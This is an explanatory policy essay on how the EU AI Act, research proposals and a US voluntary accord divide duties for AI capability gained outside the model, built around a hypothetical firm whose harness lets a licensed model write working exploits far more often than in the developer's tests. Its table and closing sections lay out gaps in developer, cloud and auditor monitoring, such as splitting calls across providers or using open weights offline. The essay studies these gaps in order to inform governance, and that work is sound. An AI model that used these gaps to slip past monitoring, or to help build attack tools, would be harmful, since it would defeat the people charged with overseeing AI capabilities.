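The AI Act gives one set of duties to the provider of a general-purpose model and another to the provider of a system built on it. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that supplies its model to another business in the EU remains the model's provider, and the business that builds a product on it may be the system's provider. A company that sells a product built on its own model has both sets of duties.

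Model providers must give system builders enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what this should include, such as intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration instructions and details of the training data. The list doesn't include the results of the developer's evaluations, which belong in a separate file that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can request. A builder could therefore learn how to connect a model without learning what the developer's testers got it to do. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from giving builders this information unless the model poses a systemic risk.

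A code of practice sets out measures that model providers can take to comply with their duties, though they may choose other adequate measures. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

Providers of "high-risk" systems have the heaviest duties. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the main high-risk areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company can also take on a provider's duties by rebranding or substantially modifying someone else's system, or by giving a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk (European Commission, *Article 25*).

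Suppose a firm of twelve people licenses a large developer's model and calls it over the internet. The firm builds a harness that searches software for security flaws and proves each one by writing a working attack. The model succeeded on 15% of programs in the developer's tests but succeeds on 50% in the firm's harness. The firm sells the product to companies that want to check their own software, though a criminal could use it on someone else's.

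This product probably isn't high-risk under the Act, because finding software flaws is not in itself one of the listed areas, though a crude program that ranks job applicants probably is high-risk. The firm may have some transparency duties, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain, but telling people that they are dealing with an AI would do little to reduce the risk of attacks.

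The firm doesn't become the provider of a new model either, because it hasn't trained the model any further. The Commission's one-third test for further training is a guide to whether a firm has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original training compute of a model with systemic risk, it can use a third of the EU threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

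The Commission justifies the rule partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. The same argument applies to a harness that the developer never thought of trying. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the court would have to read the word "modify" very broadly to cover software that leaves the model unchanged.

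Supervision is divided too. The AI Office has exclusive responsibility for some systems that come from the same corporate group as their model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The firm uses another company's model, so a national authority would normally supervise its product while the AI Office supervised the model. Neither has an obvious duty to compare the product's capabilities with the model's.

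Dividing the duties is harder if the firm also buys its search tool from one company and its sandbox from another. The Act gives some responsibilities to companies that supply parts for high-risk systems, but CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often more complex than the Act's fixed roles.

### Three sources of capability outside the model

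Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) argue that regulators need more options. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three "non-model gains" that make a developer's pre-release tests less informative.

The first is inference gain, which comes from using more compute on each task. One method of combining a model's own answers made Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. This matters for regulation because developers can't put lasting safeguards on a model that anyone can download and alter.

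Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds and other additions to a model. Google's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Goemans and colleagues also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. The researchers count fine-tuning for a narrow use as a systems gain, although it changes the model's weights.

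Asset gain comes from giving a model something that its developer doesn't have, such as classified weapons research, undisclosed software flaws or data on dangerous pathogens. A developer without the asset couldn't discover this gain, however much it worked on the harness. But few organisations hold such assets, so the problem is mainly limited to governments and their partners. Developers could work with security agencies to test a model with the restricted material, but results with one secret data set may be a poor guide to results with another.

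Goemans and colleagues expect further gains from robots, models that keep learning after release, and interactions among large numbers of agents.

### Who could act, and what they could see

Goemans and colleagues would keep the developer's duty to test its model. Because finding the most a model could ever do is becoming impractical, the developer would instead test what someone could get out of it with a given budget and amount of time. After release, the developer would watch agent leaderboards, GitHub, Reddit and research papers for better harnesses and test the model again. This should work well for harnesses that people publish, but criminals have no reason to publish theirs. A developer that finds a new danger in an open-weight model also can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

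System rules would give duties to the builder, who can test the whole product and knows how it works. The paper would apply them only to systems much more capable than their base model, especially in coding, AI research and cybersecurity. Most products, such as language-learning apps, would not qualify. It would be hard to find the few that do, because a huge number of builders make such products. Someone has to measure a product's gain over its base model to know whether the rules cover it, but a builder outside the rules has no duty to measure anything.

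**Company rules** would apply to the organisation as a whole. A company might need a safety committee, channels for staff to report concerns, and a review before it deploys a model with extended reasoning or a new scaffold. Stricter rules would require the company to register or get authorisation. The company can see its unreleased systems and internal experiments, which outsiders can't. But these rules work badly when many unconnected people build on open weights, and a licensing system could protect large companies from new competitors. Goemans and colleagues also warn that internal reviews can turn into box-ticking. A company could meet a requirement to have a safety committee even if the committee barely examined the systems it approved.

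Agent rules would govern what an agent may do and how others can identify it. The business running an agent could restrict its access, and online services could require a unique ID that links it to someone responsible. These measures make an agent's actions visible, but they don't reveal how capable it is. They also depend on services refusing agents without an ID, and they wouldn't stop an agent from looking for flaws in a copied program on its owner's computer. The paper treats better tests of groups of agents as the first step, since testing one model alone can't show how several will interact.

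**Cloud rules** would rely on the companies that rent out computing power, which could check customers' identities, scan some activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual amounts of inference. Privacy law and business contracts may forbid much of this, and customers who run a model on rented hardware can be harder to monitor than those who use a model hosted by the cloud company. Heavy computation alone is also a poor sign of danger, since a busy chatbot can use as much computing power as a long attack.

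Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, ten of whom are building something dangerous. An alarm that catches 90% of dangerous customers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag nine dangerous customers and about 1,000 harmless ones. If a second, independent alarm catches 90% and wrongly flags 1%, about eight dangerous customers and ten harmless ones would set off both. Goemans and colleagues similarly think cloud monitoring is most promising when it combines several signals. But the signals may not be independent. A security company that tests its own software could set off both alarms, because its work looks like an attacker's and uses a lot of compute.

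The paper also recommends preparing society in case all these rules fail. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps no matter whose harness was used to design them.

### Two objections

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the model still limits what any harness or token budget can achieve. Many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so regulating those models might be enough. They reply that even if the most capable systems still need frontier models, gains from outside the model let more people reach a dangerous level of capability.

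That reply is convincing for dangers with a fixed threshold, such as making a particular pathogen, where a system only needs to be good enough. The Qwen example also gives it some support. But better open-weight models also make more capability available, and that gain comes from the models themselves. The paper doesn't separate the two effects, so it makes a good case for looking beyond the frontier but a weaker one for giving system builders new duties. Goemans and colleagues accept part of the objection, since they want to add to the rules for models rather than replace them.

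The other objection is that the alternatives are premature or unworkable, and that pursuing all of them would spread limited resources thinly. Goemans and colleagues reply that they don't claim every option is ready, but they want researchers to prepare now because waiting until model rules have clearly failed would leave nothing to replace them.

This justifies research and trial schemes, which cost little compared with being unprepared, but not yet new legal duties. It also hardly answers the worry about resources, because the paper gives little guidance on which option to develop first. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company could benefit if system builders took on some of the responsibility. However, Google also builds systems and runs a cloud business, so several of the proposed rules would apply to it.

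### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, centre their proposal on rules for companies. They argue that danger often comes from how a company combines its models, software and staff, and that a law aimed at individual models will miss this. A company might have a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge about pathogens, and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might look acceptable alone, but a system containing both would be dangerous.

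Their sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year researching and developing advanced general-purpose models. The company would report regularly on major new capabilities in any model or system that it trains, stores or deploys. It might also have to report between regular reports if it made a decision likely to raise capability substantially. Nobody would need to decide whether a changed harness or a fine-tuned model counts as "new", which is an advantage when developers change both every few weeks.

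The obvious way to avoid a spending limit is to split the spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot in such a small industry, and point out that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one.

The sample law's definition of spending leaves a less obvious gap, because it counts only work intended to develop or train advanced models. A company that spent $2 billion on harnesses for other people's models, and trained none of its own, would apparently fall outside the law. Lawmakers could fix this by counting spending on systems too, but they would then need to decide which ordinary software counts as part of an AI system.

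Ball and Ramakrishnan would exclude small firms from the rules to protect start-ups and let regulators concentrate on the frontier. They are wary of rules that depend on how people use AI, because such rules can apply very widely. They argue that a 2025 Texas bill could have required a small business to write a risk assessment just for advertising a job on social media.

They concede that their approach may miss too much if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. They mainly recommend strengthening critical infrastructure, because rules on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Their case for regulating frontier companies still holds, but it doesn't cover what a small firm can do with a good harness.

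### The White House commitments

The United States has adopted a voluntary version of company rules. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

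According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies later agreed that each should have a safety team, an auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

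Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that the law could require independent auditors and a risk officer who reports to the board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties and leaves room for later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start".

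The monitoring is meant to continue during deployment, so it could include a signatory's own harnesses, depending on what the auditor examines. Because safety results can change with the harness, an auditor who checked only tests of the bare model could miss a problem in the company's coding agent. The accord also leaves out large companies that build systems on other people's models. Microsoft, whose diagnostic harness runs on models from several developers, is not among the six signatories.

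### Who would notice the firm's harness?

The twelve-person firm would have different duties, or none, under each of these approaches:

| Approach | Who might notice | What they could do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model testing | The developer, from the firm's traffic or published results | Retest the model in a similar harness, add safeguards or cut off the firm | The developer may have promised not to read customers' data |
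| System rules | The firm, from its own tests | Test for misuse, check buyers and limit the product's targets | The firm has to know that the rules cover it |
| Company rules | The developer, if it has to monitor its customers | Report the risk and change its terms | The firm spends far less than $1 billion |
| Agent rules | The owner of a computer that the agent attacks | Trace the agent to the firm and block it | Attacks can be prepared offline |
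| Cloud rules | The company hosting the model | Alert the developer or the authorities | The host may see only the developer's combined traffic |
| White House accord | The developer's auditor | Report weak monitoring to the board committee | The firm hasn't signed, and the commitments are voluntary |

The firm would notice first, because it measured the rise from 15% to 50%, but it also has the least reason to tell anyone. If the law applied only to systems with a proven dangerous capability, the firm could avoid it by not running the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn of the same incentive for frontier developers. Requiring every builder in a few sensitive fields to run a standard set of tests would take away the option of not testing, though regulators would still have to find the builders.

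The developer could act fastest, since it can cut off the firm's access. It may also be able to see more of the system's work than expected, because the model retains nothing between calls and the harness has to send instructions, code and the results of earlier attacks to the developer's servers each time. In principle, the developer could learn from those records that the model was succeeding far more often than in its own tests. Privacy promises and the number of customers make this difficult. If a harness divided its calls among several companies' models, each developer would also have only part of the record.

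A developer could deal with some of this in its licence, by requiring customers who build hacking tools to run its tests and report the results. Such a condition would cover small firms without making regulators register every business that uses AI. But strict conditions might drive customers to a competitor, unless the law required all large developers to impose them.

None of this works if the firm downloads an open-weight model, because the developer then receives no traffic and has no access to withdraw. If the firm also owns its computers, no cloud company is involved, and only the firm, its customers and eventually its victims could notice. System rules would still apply to the firm, but a regulator would have to find the firm before ordering it to stop selling the product. If the harness had already leaked, anyone with the same weights could keep using it even after such an order.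 Software companies would then have to find and fix the flaws in their products before attackers used them, perhaps with the same tool.
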